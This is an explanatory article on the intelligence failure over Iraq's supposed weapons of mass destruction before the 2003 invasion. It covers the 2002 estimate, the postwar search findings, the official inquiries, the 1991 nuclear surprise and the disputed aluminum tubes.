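# The 2003 Iraq weapons intelligence failure and the decision to strike on uncertain estimates

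## What was claimed about Iraq's weapons and what was found

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the intelligence services of the United States, Britain and several other countries concluded that Iraq held chemical and biological weapons. Most of the American agencies also thought it was rebuilding a nuclear weapons program. President George W. Bush and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, made these three kinds of weapons, known together as weapons of mass destruction (WMD), their main public argument for invading and removing Iraq's ruler, Saddam Hussein. Search teams worked through the country for more than a year after the invasion and found no stockpiles and no program to make such weapons. Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s, many of them in secret, and afterwards could not prove it.

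### The October 2002 estimate

The fullest statement of the American view is a National Intelligence Estimate, a document that gives the US intelligence agencies' coordinated judgment on a question and notes who disagrees. Several members of the Senate's intelligence committee asked for it in September 2002, when the debate about military action had already begun. The agencies had never written such an estimate on Iraq's WMD before, and their last joint assessment of the whole subject dated from December 2000 (Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, 2004, *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*). They issued the classified text at the start of October, and three days later the director of the CIA published an unclassified paper. The committee describes the two documents' key judgments as almost identical in its chapter *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass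 Destruction Programs*. They differed because some of the original wording stayed secret until the White House released excerpts in July 2003. An appendix from the Australian Parliament, *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, marks the phrases and sentences left out of the unclassified paper.

In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies stated how confident they were in their main judgments. They had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles, and that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, all its weapons programs. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but would probably have one by 2007 to 2009. They had low confidence in their judgments about whether Saddam would attack the United States or give weapons to al-Qaeda. They also admitted that they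 lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programs and had little on the chemical stockpile, although they estimated its size.

Two intelligence offices dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau thought Saddam still wanted nuclear weapons, but that the detected activities were not compelling evidence that he had restarted a program to build them. The intelligence chief of the US Air Force, the service that knew most about unmanned aircraft, judged from the small size of Iraq's new drone that it was mainly for reconnaissance.

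### What the searchers found

After the invasion, the US secretary of defense and the director of the CIA commissioned the Iraq Survey Group, a US-led team with British and Australian members, to find out what weapons Iraq had possessed. The group worked from May 2003 to September 2004, according to *Finding the Truth* by Charles Duelfer, who wrote its main report and had been deputy head of the UN inspectors. Senator Carl Levin said at a hearing in October 2004 that the group had about 1,750 staff and had visited 1,200 suspect sites. The Senate Armed Services Committee published the hearing as *The Report of the Special Advisor to the Director of Central Intelligence* (2005).

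The table compares the estimate with the findings. The right-hand column draws mainly on the Iraq Survey Group's key findings (2004), which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, and on the comparison in *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the presidential WMD Commission's report (2005).

| Weapon type | What the agencies judged in October 2002 | What the searchers found |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq began reconstituting (restarting) its program around December 1998 and, if left unchecked, would probably have a bomb before 2010. | Saddam ended the program in 1991. No evidence of a concerted effort to restart it. The ability to do so decayed over the following years. |
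| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons and mobile plants that could match its entire pre-1991 output within three to six months. Even chances that it had a smallpox weapon. | Iraq apparently destroyed its undeclared weapons in 1991 and 1992 and gave up the program in the mid-1990s. No evidence of mobile plants or of smallpox stocks. |
| Chemical | Iraq was again making mustard and nerve agents and probably held between 100 and 500 metric tons, much of it added in the past year. | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stockpile in 1991. No credible sign of production afterwards. A small number of old, abandoned munitions turned up. |
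| Drones | Iraq was developing a drone probably meant to deliver biological agent. | Iraq had small drones and had tested some beyond the permitted range. The WMD Commission lists the biological purpose among the errors. |
| Missiles | Iraq was deploying missiles that could fly farther than the UN limit of 150 km. It also kept a hidden force of up to a few dozen Scud-type missiles. | Right about the range. No evidence of hidden Scuds. |

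Missile range was "just about the only thing" the agencies got right, according to the WMD Commission, and it was also the easiest. The UN let Iraq build missiles with a range under 150 km, so the factories, the engineers and many of the test flights could be observed, and the open question was how far a known missile could fly. Analysts inferred the claim about hidden Scuds from gaps in Iraq's accounts rather than from observation, and it proved wrong along with the others.

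The other findings in the table are less certain than they look. In October 2004 Duelfer told the senators that he still found it difficult to judge whether Iraq had attempted mobile biological production. The Commission was firmer five months later. It found that nearly all the reporting on mobile plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. Duelfer also could not say definitively whether anyone had moved material out of Iraq before the war. The searchers could not open every dump of conventional shells, looters had stripped some laboratories, and the officials they questioned were afraid of prosecution. Few documents existed to check the officials' accounts against, because Saddam tended to hint at what he wanted instead of giving explicit orders. Duelfer nevertheless judged that Iraq had no retained stocks, and so many searchers would have been unlikely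 to miss a stockpile large enough to be militarily useful.

The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam wanted to recreate a WMD capability once UN sanctions ended, starting with missiles and battlefield chemical weapons, and that by 2003 Iraq could have produced large quantities of mustard agent within three to six months of deciding to. Supporters of the war have cited these conclusions ever since, but the evidence for them is weaker than the evidence for the findings on stocks. The group found no written plan for a revival and no planning staff. It inferred the aim from Saddam's infrequent remarks and from what his lieutenants thought he wanted, and some of the chemical capacity was of a kind that any civilian chemical industry would have. Levin made a more basic objection at the hearing, that the administration had argued for war on the ground that the weapons existed, which was a different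 argument from one about future intentions.

Saddam did not have weapons of mass destruction, but he explained after his capture that he had deliberately left the world unsure in order to deter Iran. Duelfer reports this in the message that opens the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004). Saddam's officials believed that missiles and chemical shells had saved Iraq in its war with Iran in the 1980s, and that the threat of chemical and biological weapons had kept American troops out of Baghdad in 1991. Saddam also wanted the sanctions lifted, so he tried to look disarmed while still deterring Iran.

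### From the ceasefire to the invasion

Most of this sequence follows Duelfer's message.

- April 1991: A US-led coalition has driven Iraq out of Kuwait. In Resolution 687 the UN Security Council makes disarmament a condition of the ceasefire: Iraq must give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programs and any missile with a range above 150 km, under inspection, and sanctions stay until it does.
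- Summer 1991: Inspectors from UNSCOM, the UN's special commission for Iraq, and from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handles the nuclear side, catch Iraq cheating. Saddam decides to get rid of his existing stocks. He keeps some production capacity that he can pass off as civilian, and admits nothing about biological weapons.
- August 1995: Husayn Kamil, Saddam's son-in-law and the manager of all the weapons programs, defects to Jordan. Iraq has to concede that it has been hiding things for four years.
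- 1996: Iraq destroys Al Hakam, its main biological weapons plant, under UN supervision. It also accepts the Oil-for-Food program, which lets it sell oil under UN control. By Duelfer's figures its revenues grow from about $250 million that year to $2.76 billion in 2001, a good part of it through corruption of the scheme.
- December 1998: After months of obstruction the inspectors leave, and the United States and Britain bomb Iraq for several days.
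- December 1999: The Security Council creates a new inspectorate, UNMOVIC. Iraq ignores the resolution and pays no price for it.
- September 2001: Al-Qaeda attacks New York and Washington. Saddam, close to outlasting the sanctions, does not grasp for months how far this has changed his position.
- September and October 2002: Bush takes the case to the UN, and Iraq agrees to readmit inspectors. The agencies issue their estimate, and Congress authorizes the use of force.
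- November 2002: The Security Council passes Resolution 1441, a tougher demand for disclosure, and inspections resume.
- February 2003: Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the American evidence to the Security Council. UN experts examine Iraq's Al Samud II missile, and the UN prohibits it and orders its destruction.
- March 2003: The inspectors have reported no evidence of stockpiles or restarted programs, though, as Arms Control Today later noted, they could not account for everything Iraq once had. They withdraw with the missiles only partly destroyed, and the invasion begins.

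Apart from a yearly IAEA check on some declared uranium, no inspectors worked in Iraq between December 1998 and November 2002. The agencies said Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and invested more heavily in biological weapons during this period, when inspectors were not there to contradict them.

### The inquiries and their limits

Most of what the public knows about how the error happened comes from four official inquiries, each of which covered only the questions within its mandate.

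The Senate intelligence committee reported first, in July 2004, on how the agencies had collected and analyzed the evidence. It postponed examining how the administration had used the resulting intelligence, and did not finish that work until 2008. The British review under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, was also published in July 2004. It was asked to compare the intelligence that the British government had gathered, assessed and used before the war with what the searchers were finding. It chose to look at structures and procedures rather than the conduct of individuals.

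Bush created the WMD Commission by executive order in February 2004, and it reported on 31 March 2005. Its chairmen were Laurence Silberman, a Republican judge, and Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator. The commissioners had access to everything the agencies had used, including the articles on Iraq in the President's Daily Brief, the short intelligence digest that the president receives each morning. They blamed the failure on poor collection and poor analysis, and they cleared the administration of pressuring analysts, a finding that critics dispute. Because they had no authority to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence, their findings cover only how the estimates were made.

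The inquiry led by Sir John Chilcot, a retired British official, had a much broader mandate than the other inquiries, including every American one. It covered Britain's whole involvement in Iraq from 2001 to 2009, including the decision to go to war. It did not publish its report until July 2016, and it did not rule on whether the war was legal.

### Hypothesis and presumption

A preventive war aims to stop a threat that may grow later, while a preemptive war responds to an attack believed to be imminent. By these definitions the invasion of Iraq was preventive, although the Bush administration spoke of preemption. Its own agencies estimated that Iraq was several years from a bomb unless it bought fissile material abroad, and they wrote that Iraq appeared for now to be holding back from terrorist attacks on the United States. Preventive war depends heavily on intelligence, because a government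 that strikes early has to rely on an estimate of what another state is hiding and what it will do with it years later.

Concluding that a weapons program exists when it does not is a false positive, and missing a real one is a false negative. American agencies made both errors about Iraq. They badly underestimated its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and in 2002 they described as active a program that had ended eleven years earlier. Analysts who require less proof to avoid missing another program will detect more real ones, but they will also report more that do not exist.

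Much of the evidence involved dual-use items, which have both permitted and forbidden uses. The standard example is Al Hakam, a plant that Iraq passed off as a maker of protein for animal feed. The story was believable because similar equipment can grow either the protein or the bacteria for a weapon.

How much a sighting of such equipment should change anyone's opinion depends partly on the prior, the probability given to the claim before the new evidence came in. For Iraq the prior was high, and reasonably so, because Saddam had used chemical weapons on Iranians and on his own population and had deceived inspectors for years. The answer also depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For example, one would expect gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old weapons if it was hiding missiles, but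 also if it had destroyed them in secret and kept poor records. Evidence that is about equally likely in both cases has a ratio near one and should leave opinion roughly where it was, however suspicious it looks.

The WMD Commission's central criticism was that the analysts' starting hypothesis, that Iraq had kept some weapons and wanted more, had "hardened into a presumption." Analysts came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. Some treated contrary information as a further sign of Iraqi concealment, so evidence could strengthen the belief but hardly weaken it. The commission did not fault analysts for starting from the hypothesis, or for missing decisions known only to a handful of Saddam's closest advisers. It thought that even a spy among those advisers would have left doubts. It did not claim that the agencies should have declared Iraq disarmed, but it thought they could have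 been less wrong and more candid about how little they knew.

The estimate itself shows this presumption. The agencies said they had high confidence that they were failing to detect portions of Iraq's programs. They attributed this to denial and deception, the intelligence term for a target's efforts to hide its activities and mislead observers. Iraq had practiced both. But the agencies had treated a lack of evidence, with high confidence, as a sign of a hidden program, when an abandoned program would produce the same lack of evidence.

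## The 1991 discovery that Iraq's nuclear program had been underestimated

In November 1990, while Iraqi troops held Kuwait, the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program to build one. UN inspectors uncovered such a program after the war. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* quotes a statement that it went "far beyond what had been assessed by any intelligence organization". The commission thought this humbling discovery strongly influenced American estimates of Iraq through the early 1990s and afterwards.

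### What the inspectors found

Making a uranium bomb requires enrichment, which raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 from under one percent in natural uranium to about 90 percent. Iraq was attempting this by several methods at once. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) valued the whole effort at $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years, with some 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Both men had served on the inspection teams, and Kay had led three.

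Most of the effort went into electromagnetic separation. A machine called a calutron sends a beam of uranium ions through a strong magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter isotope more sharply, so operators can collect the two isotopes separately. The United States had built calutrons for its first atomic bomb and had serious trouble scaling them up. Iraqi engineers started from unclassified American data from that period and added modern electronic controls. Their plant at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, had a hall designed for 70 machines. When the bombing began, 8 were running and 17 were being assembled. At full performance, the plant would have produced 15 to 30 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs. A duplicate plant stood farther north, at Ash Sharqat.

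Iraq also had European centrifuge designs and large stocks of imported parts, had secretly separated a few grams of plutonium, and was designing an implosion bomb at Al Atheer. The centrifuge parts were so much better than the machines Iraq handed over that Davis and Kay worried that Iraq was hiding a centrifuge plant. They had some reason to worry, because Iraq was still concealing Rashdiyah, where it had developed its centrifuges.

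Experts disagree about how close Iraq had come to a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that it was 18 to 30 months from having enough material for one, but they did not know whether the Iraqis could have made all 70 machines work as designed. Tarmiya's declared output was about 600 grams of uranium enriched to an average of 4 percent. CIA director George Tenet cited a 1996 IAEA report that Iraq could have finished a first device as early as late 1992 (*Statement by Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet*, 2003). A former inspector wrote in the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* that the program was expected to yield large amounts of material by the mid-1990s. By any of these estimates, American intelligence had underestimated Iraq's progress.

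### Why the agencies had missed it

Iraqi officials told the inspectors that they had turned to secret enrichment after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor in 1981. They built the first calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research site that the IAEA visited regularly. The agency was there to check Iraq's declared nuclear material, and it had never used its power to call a special inspection. Iraq ordered unfinished iron cores for the magnets from Europe to avoid raising suspicion, then finished them at home. Tarmiya had no air defenses or multiple fences that might have revealed its purpose, although the surrounding area was a military exclusion zone.

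The concealment worked partly because experts were looking for centrifuges. Most of them had concluded that Iraq was pursuing these, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. Hardly anyone thought a modern state would choose calutrons, and few had considered how much new electronics could improve them. Any research laboratory could also buy this kind of equipment freely. One outsider, the physicist André Gsponer, says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he had worked out Iraq's intention in 1979, but he wrote his report on it only after the discovery. Davis and Kay suggest that the concealment also worked because Washington had leaned toward Iraq during the Iran-Iraq War.

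Luck played a large part in the discovery. An American plane that had been diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the main building at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. A defector who described himself as an engineer on the calutron project helped the inspectors understand the site.

Iraq kept lying while the inspectors were in the country. Its April 1991 declaration left out Tarmiya, Ash Sharqat, Al Atheer and the centrifuge sites, according to *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of IAEA reports. In June, guards stopped a team at the gate of a military compound near Fallujah. From a water tower, the inspectors saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back. They chased the trucks and photographed the calutron parts while Iraqis fired at them. Iraq then admitted enriching uranium, but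 it denied designing a bomb until October, after another team had found the design papers in Baghdad. Analysts who followed this had good reason to think that Iraq would cheat again and that their own agencies might not notice.

### The estimates from 1993 to 1997

The IAEA had destroyed or disabled most of the known program by November 1992, and by February 1994 it had removed all known weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq. In 1993 most American agencies expected Iraq to speed up its nuclear program quickly if sanctions ended, and especially if inspections ended. In 1994 their joint committee on atomic energy judged that the Iraqi government was determined to rebuild the program in secret but had not yet begun. The committee expected it to choose centrifuges and to work hard at hiding them. This forecast was sensible, but it meant that any purchase resembling centrifuge parts would seem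 to confirm it.

The agencies thought that Iraq would need five to seven years from the start of a dedicated centrifuge program to produce enough material for a bomb. The committee repeated this figure in October 1997, six years after the war, but it had no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted and could not say whether it had. If Iraq had begun straight after the war, it might already have the material or be within a year of it; otherwise, the bomb was at least five years away. The estimate of how long the work would take was reasonable, but a president could not use it to judge how urgent the problem was.

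### Husayn Kamil's testimony

Husayn Kamil (often spelled Hussein Kamel), who had run Iraq's weapons programs until he defected to Jordan in August 1995, was the best-placed witness on what Iraq still had. On 22 August he talked for about three hours with Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, and officials of UNSCOM and the IAEA. According to their record of the meeting, *Note for the File*, he said that he had ordered the destruction of all chemical weapons and that no biological weapons or missiles remained. When asked whether any nuclear work continued, he said no. But Iraq had kept the nuclear blueprints on microfiche, along with missile blueprints and molds, and its Special Guards were hiding two Scud launchers. He called keeping the launchers "the first step to return to production".

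There were reasons to doubt Kamil. He contradicted himself on whether the destruction came before or after the inspectors arrived, often could not remember details, and had directed much of the concealment himself. But he had just announced that he would work against Saddam's government, and he had nothing obvious to gain by saying it had no weapons. The IAEA's findings were also consistent with the nuclear part of his account. According to FAS, by 1998 the agency had found no indication that Iraq retained any practical capability to produce weapon material, and no significant discrepancy between its own findings and Iraq's latest declaration. The agency warned that this did not prove that nothing existed, and thought it prudent to assume that Iraq had kept documents and sample components, which was close to what Kamil had described.

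Kamil's defection nevertheless raised more suspicion than it removed, because it forced Iraq to admit four years of deception. According to Tenet, all the American agencies judged from 1995 onward that Iraq retained biological weapons. President Bush cited Kamil in his address of 7 October 2002, according to Democracy Now!. Kamil's statement that the weapons were gone became public only when Newsweek reported it in its issue of 3 March 2003, the month of the invasion, according to FAIR's *Star Witness on Iraq Said Weapons Were Destroyed*. Kamil had returned to Iraq in 1996 and died violently soon afterwards.

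### From the end of inspections to December 2000

Before the inspectors left at the end of 1998, the agencies' human sources disagreed. Some described low-level theoretical research for a weapon, while others said all nuclear work had stopped. In 1999 the joint committee still had no specific evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program, and noted only that Iraq had more opportunity for secret research. In December 2000 the agencies judged that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps toward rebuilding the program.

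That judgment was right if the Iraq Survey Group's later findings are correct. The analysts who made it knew about the 1991 discovery, had gone two years without inspectors and believed that Saddam wanted a bomb, but they still reported that they saw no evidence that he was building one.

### How the fear of a second surprise entered the 2002 judgments

Less than two years later, most of the agencies declared that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the joint estimates, later observed that analysts had begun to worry that year about another "surprise similar to the one in 1991". When Tenet defended the estimate in August 2003, he wrote that other agencies had recorded their doubts about its nuclear evidence, but that many people reading those doubts "almost certainly recalled" how far Iraq had once got without American knowledge.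 He thought this made the evidence for reconstitution "more important".

The Congressional Research Service (2005) suggested that senior officials may have discounted some analysts' conclusions because they remembered that the agencies had earlier underestimated Iraq's nuclear program. The CIA's own review, dated January 2006 and published by the National Security Archive (2012), blamed analysts for not considering Iraq's deceptive behavior from the viewpoint of a paranoid dictatorship.

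Most of this evidence is testimony that institutions gave afterward to explain their own mistake, and overlearning a lesson is a more comfortable explanation than poor analysis. The memory of 1991 also cannot by itself explain why the agencies changed their minds after December 2000, because it was, if anything, fresher in 1994 and 1997, when they reported no restart of the nuclear program.

The WMD Commission dates the change to early 2001, when reports came in that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA took for centrifuge parts. This was about six months before the attacks of 11 September, so the attacks cannot have started the change. The tubes were only part of the cause. The Department of Energy thought they were probably for rockets, but other dual-use purchases, activity at suspect sites and signs that Iraq was reassembling its nuclear staff still led it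 to accept that Iraq was reconstituting its nuclear program. The commission says the history of underestimating Iraq affected how analysts saw those purchases.

The influence of 11 September on the nuclear judgment is harder to trace. The attacks revealed nothing about Iraqi centrifuges, but they made the possible harm from missing a program look much greater. That is a good reason to act on a lower probability that a program exists, but not to raise the reported estimate. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) thought the agencies' unclassified judgments had stayed fairly reasonable until 2002, and that the shift that year "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence from policymakers. The WMD Commission found no such pressure. The two chronologies are compatible, since the CIA could have changed its view of the tubes in 2001 and the agencies together could have hardened their public position a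 year later.

Two comparisons also suggest that the memory of 1991 does not explain the later overestimate by itself. The State Department's intelligence bureau knew the same history and saw the same tubes, but it found no compelling reason to think that the five-to-seven-year timeline had begun. In Britain, if the shock of 1991 had been the main influence, the nuclear assessments should have been the most inflated, because the nuclear program was the one everybody had missed. But Lord Butler's review, in passages quoted by openDemocracy, praised the British nuclear assessments and found the chemical and biological ones less complete. *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*, from the Chilcot inquiry, notes that the review did find signs of worst-case estimating that was not always declared. The memory probably had little effect by itself but made ambiguous purchases look more like evidence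 of a nuclear program.

### When the higher prior stopped being reasonable

After 1991, it was reasonable for intelligence agencies to start from a higher probability that Iraq was hiding a nuclear program. Iraq had shown that it wanted a bomb, could organize the work and would lie about it. The agencies had also learned that failing to detect a program was weak evidence that none existed.

The value of finding nothing depended on how thoroughly inspectors searched. Before the war, the IAEA checked only declared material. By the mid-1990s, its inspectors were making unannounced visits, questioning staff and sampling air, water and vegetation across the country. Finding nothing in 1997 was therefore much better evidence that Iraq had no active weapons program than finding nothing in 1990. The lack of findings became weaker evidence again after 1998, but by then Iraq would also have had to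 replace the buildings and equipment that the IAEA had destroyed. In 1999 and 2000, the intelligence agencies' position was that Iraq had the motive and opportunity to restart its program, but that they had no evidence it had done so. That position fairly reflected both the weaker evidence and Iraq's need to rebuild.

An example with invented numbers shows how an analyst could count the 1991 discovery twice. Suppose one analyst puts the probability that Iraq has a secret program at 20 percent, and another, with 1991 in mind, puts it at 50 percent. They then learn of a suspicious purchase that is twice as likely if the program exists as if it does not. The first analyst should raise his estimate to about 33 percent and the second to about 67 percent. But if the second also reasons that the purchase must mean more than it seems to because Iraq fooled everyone once, and treats it as six times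 as likely, he arrives at about 86 percent. His starting estimate already took 1991 into account, so the additional confidence isn't based on anything Iraq has done since.

Tenet comes close to this mistake in defending the estimate, because he treats the memory of 1991 as a reason to give the new evidence more weight. Iraq's record of lying justified giving its denials little weight, but not treating them as signs of guilt, as the CIA did when it suggested that the Iraqis' innocent explanation of the tubes was a cover story.

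Analysts' greater suspicion of Iraq after 1991 therefore stopped being reasonable in 2001 and 2002, when they began using it to decide what ambiguous purchases were for. The agencies could have remained just as suspicious of Saddam while repeating their December 2000 judgment and adding that they disagreed about the purpose of equipment Iraq was buying. Instead, most of them concluded that Iraq had begun restarting its nuclear program. They forecast a bomb between 2007 and 2009, which matches the earlier estimate of five to seven years, counted from 2002.

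## The aluminum tubes

An order for aluminum tubes did more than any other purchase to change the agencies' minds. In March 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy about 60,000 tubes made of 7075-T6, an unusually strong alloy. Each was to be 900 mm long and 81 mm across, with walls 3.3 mm thick. Later that year Jordanian authorities seized a shipment, and American analysts obtained samples. The order was illegal whatever its purpose, because UN sanctions barred Iraq from importing such tubes. The agencies disagreed about whether Iraq wanted the tubes as rotors for gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium, or as casings for a small artillery rocket.

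According to *Case Study*, the agencies misjudged Iraq's nuclear program chiefly because most of them were wrong about the aluminum tubes. The WMD Commission judged the mistake harshly because the agencies could have avoided it without predicting the future or guessing Saddam's intentions. How well the tubes suited a rocket or a centrifuge was largely an engineering question, and the agencies either had the facts or could have got them.

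### What a centrifuge rotor has to do

In a gas centrifuge, a thin-walled tube called the rotor holds uranium hexafluoride gas and spins in a vacuum. The spinning pushes the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, slightly harder toward the wall, so the gas nearer the middle becomes a little richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas only slightly, a plant passes it through thousands of them, linked in a cascade, which must run continuously for months or years.

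A centrifuge's output rises steeply with the speed of its rotor wall, so designers spin the rotor as fast as the material can stand. The stress pulling a thin rotor apart is roughly the metal's density times the square of the wall's speed, so a strong, light alloy allows higher speeds. Thickening the wall does not raise the speed limit, because the added metal increases the load in proportion to the strength. It also gives the bearings and motor a heavier rotor to support and drive. At 90,000 revolutions per minute, the wall of a tube like Iraq's would move at about 365 meters a second, faster than sound in air.

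A rocket casing has to contain the pressure of burning propellant. The stress in its wall is the pressure multiplied by the tube's radius and divided by the wall's thickness, so a thicker wall makes the casing stronger but heavier. The same alloy suits both rockets and centrifuges, but the ideal tube shape is different.

### How well the tubes fitted the rocket

Iraq had for years been making the Nasser 81, an 81 mm artillery rocket that its engineers had copied from the Medusa, an Italian air-to-ground rocket. In 1996 Iraq declared to the IAEA that it made the casings from 7075-T6 aluminum. The table compares the tubes that Iraq ordered with the rocket's casing and with the two old centrifuge designs that the CIA thought the tubes resembled, which are named after their designers, Jesse Beams and Gernot Zippe.

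| | Tubes ordered from 2001 | Nasser 81 rocket, as declared in 1996 | Beams rotor | Closest Zippe rotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 900 mm | 900 mm | about 900 mm | 332 mm |
| Inside diameter | 74.4 mm | 74.4 mm | 69.9 mm | 74.2 mm |
| Wall thickness | 3.3 mm | 3.3 mm | 3.2 mm | 1 mm |
| Material | 7075-T6 aluminum | 7075-T6 aluminum | another aluminum alloy | another aluminum alloy |

The tubes matched the rocket in every respect. They came close to the Beams rotor in length and thickness and to the Zippe rotor in diameter, but matched neither design as a whole. Energy Department analysts had identified the rocket within two months of the first report and published its dimensions in August 2001. Iraq had declared a stock of more than 65,000 such tubes in 1996, according to a declassified Energy Department paper.

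The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the government's specialists on conventional ground weapons, thought it highly unlikely that the tubes were meant for rockets. It considered the walls too thick and the specifications excessive. But its two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of Iraq's Nasser 81 rocket. They told the commission that they had not received the Energy Department's paper and had no access to the IAEA's information. The commission thought they should have looked harder. The center was also wrong to find the alloy suspicious, since Russia, Switzerland and twelve other countries used it in rockets. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties* sums up the mistake by noting that the tubes were different from those in American rockets but identical to those in rockets Iraq had used for over a decade.

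The center's mistake made CIA analysts more confident that the tubes were for centrifuges, because its rocket specialists had told them that the main alternative was implausible. The analysts also gave little weight to Iraq's 1996 declaration because they thought the inspection reports left some doubt about whether the older tubes were made of the high-strength alloy. The Energy Department replied that Iraq had no plausible motive to falsely claim to have a forbidden material. The IAEA tested the old tubes in February 2003 and found that Iraq had told the truth.

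The best remaining argument against the rocket explanation was that Iraq had asked for very tight tolerances, the limits on how far a tube may depart from its stated dimensions. Such precision seemed wasteful in a rocket that flies once. The Energy Department answered that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often demand more precision than they need because they don't know which dimensions matter. It also pointed out that the tolerances were looser than those Iraq had used for its own earlier centrifuges. To turn the tubes into good rotors, Iraq would have had to machine the walls thinner, which would have made the precise finish pointless. By November 2002 the Army center itself was describing the specifications of an American rocket, the Mark 66, as "roughly comparable".

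The argument from price was weaker. In the October 2002 estimate, the agencies took Iraq's willingness to pay a "high" price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign that the purchase had high priority. But an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 a tube for tubes without the tight tolerances, and Iraq had paid about $15 to $20 for its tubes in the 1980s.

### How well they suited a centrifuge

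The commission thought this was a closer question. The CIA asked the Energy Department's Oak Ridge National Laboratory to assess the tubes. The laboratory concluded that Iraq could enrich uranium with rotors of that diameter, but would do it badly. Before the 1991 war, German engineers had helped Iraq build a prototype centrifuge with carbon-fiber rotors, which had four to five times the separation capacity of a machine made from the 81 mm tubes.

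Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 aluminum centrifuges, or 2,000 to 3,500 of the prewar type, to make enough material for one bomb a year. It was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000 centrifuges, since each tube could be cut into two rotors. A plant of that size could have produced 170 to 260 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for eight to ten bombs, but the Energy Department noted that no country trying to acquire nuclear weapons had ever operated a plant like it. The CIA explained the quantity by saying that Iraq habitually bought too much and expected to reject many of the tubes. That is possible, but if the tubes were for rockets, which Iraq fired by the thousand, the quantity needs no such explanation. The Energy Department also reported in its declassified analysis that its centrifuge experts would not have expected either the specifications or the number of the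 tubes.

The CIA had a reasonable reply to the charge that the design was inefficient. Iraq could not itself make rotors from carbon fiber or from the special steel it had also tried, and the old aluminum designs were the only ones it had built without extensive foreign help. A government under sanctions might well choose a less efficient design that it could build. But nobody had ever enriched uranium with a Beams centrifuge beyond the scale of a pilot plant. The CIA also argued that Zippe's published report, which does not state a wall thickness, was compatible with walls of up to 2.8 mm. That was still thinner than the walls of the Iraqi tubes, and the Energy Department insisted that Zippe's design needed walls much thinner than 2.8 mm. The senior intelligence officer for nuclear programs later said the department had conceded that Zippe built at least one thicker rotor, but the department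 denied conceding this.

The CIA tried to settle part of the argument by hiring a contractor to spin a tube. In the October estimate, the agencies reported that a tube had reached 60,000 revolutions per minute, but they called this only a rough indication of suitability because the contractor had not balanced the tube as full-speed operation would require. Further tests in January 2003 seemed at first to show that the tubes were too weak. The CIA objected that the contractor had mistaken failures of the test equipment for failures of the tubes. The contractor issued a correction, which the CIA took as proof that the tubes could run at 90,000 revolutions per minute.

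The corrected results covered 31 tests. In one, a tube ran at 90,000 revolutions per minute for 65 minutes without visible deformation, while others deformed at speeds only slightly higher. The Energy Department was not persuaded, because a production centrifuge has to run at full speed for years and needs a wide margin of safety. A former senior official told the commission that the tests were "like throwing a lighted match into gasoline". The tests could not have settled the main dispute, which was over what Iraq wanted the tubes for. A successful test would have shown only that the tubes could work as rotors, which the Energy Department already accepted.

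### Who held which view

| Body | Purpose of the tubes | Was Iraq restarting its nuclear program? |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) | Centrifuges | Yes, and the tubes were compelling evidence of it |
| National Security Agency and National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | Supported the CIA and DIA | Yes |
| Army's National Ground Intelligence Center | Very unlikely to be rockets | Not its subject |
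| Department of Energy | Probably rockets | Yes, on other evidence |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | Probably rockets | Not shown; at most a limited effort |
| IAEA | Probably rockets | Found no evidence of it |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | Usable in centrifuges if modified; no definitive intelligence that Iraq intended this | Thought Iraq was seeking the ability to enrich uranium |

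The four agencies in the first two rows outvoted the State and Energy departments on the tubes when they met to agree the estimate in September 2002. But the National Security Agency intercepts communications and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency studies imagery, so neither had any particular knowledge of centrifuges. A National Security Agency official later said that the agency had taken no position, but people who attended the meeting remembered otherwise. The Energy Department, which ran the national laboratories, had the government's main expertise in centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security (2003) considered the way the agencies reached agreement a major failing, because it allowed weak evidence to prevail over strong evidence.

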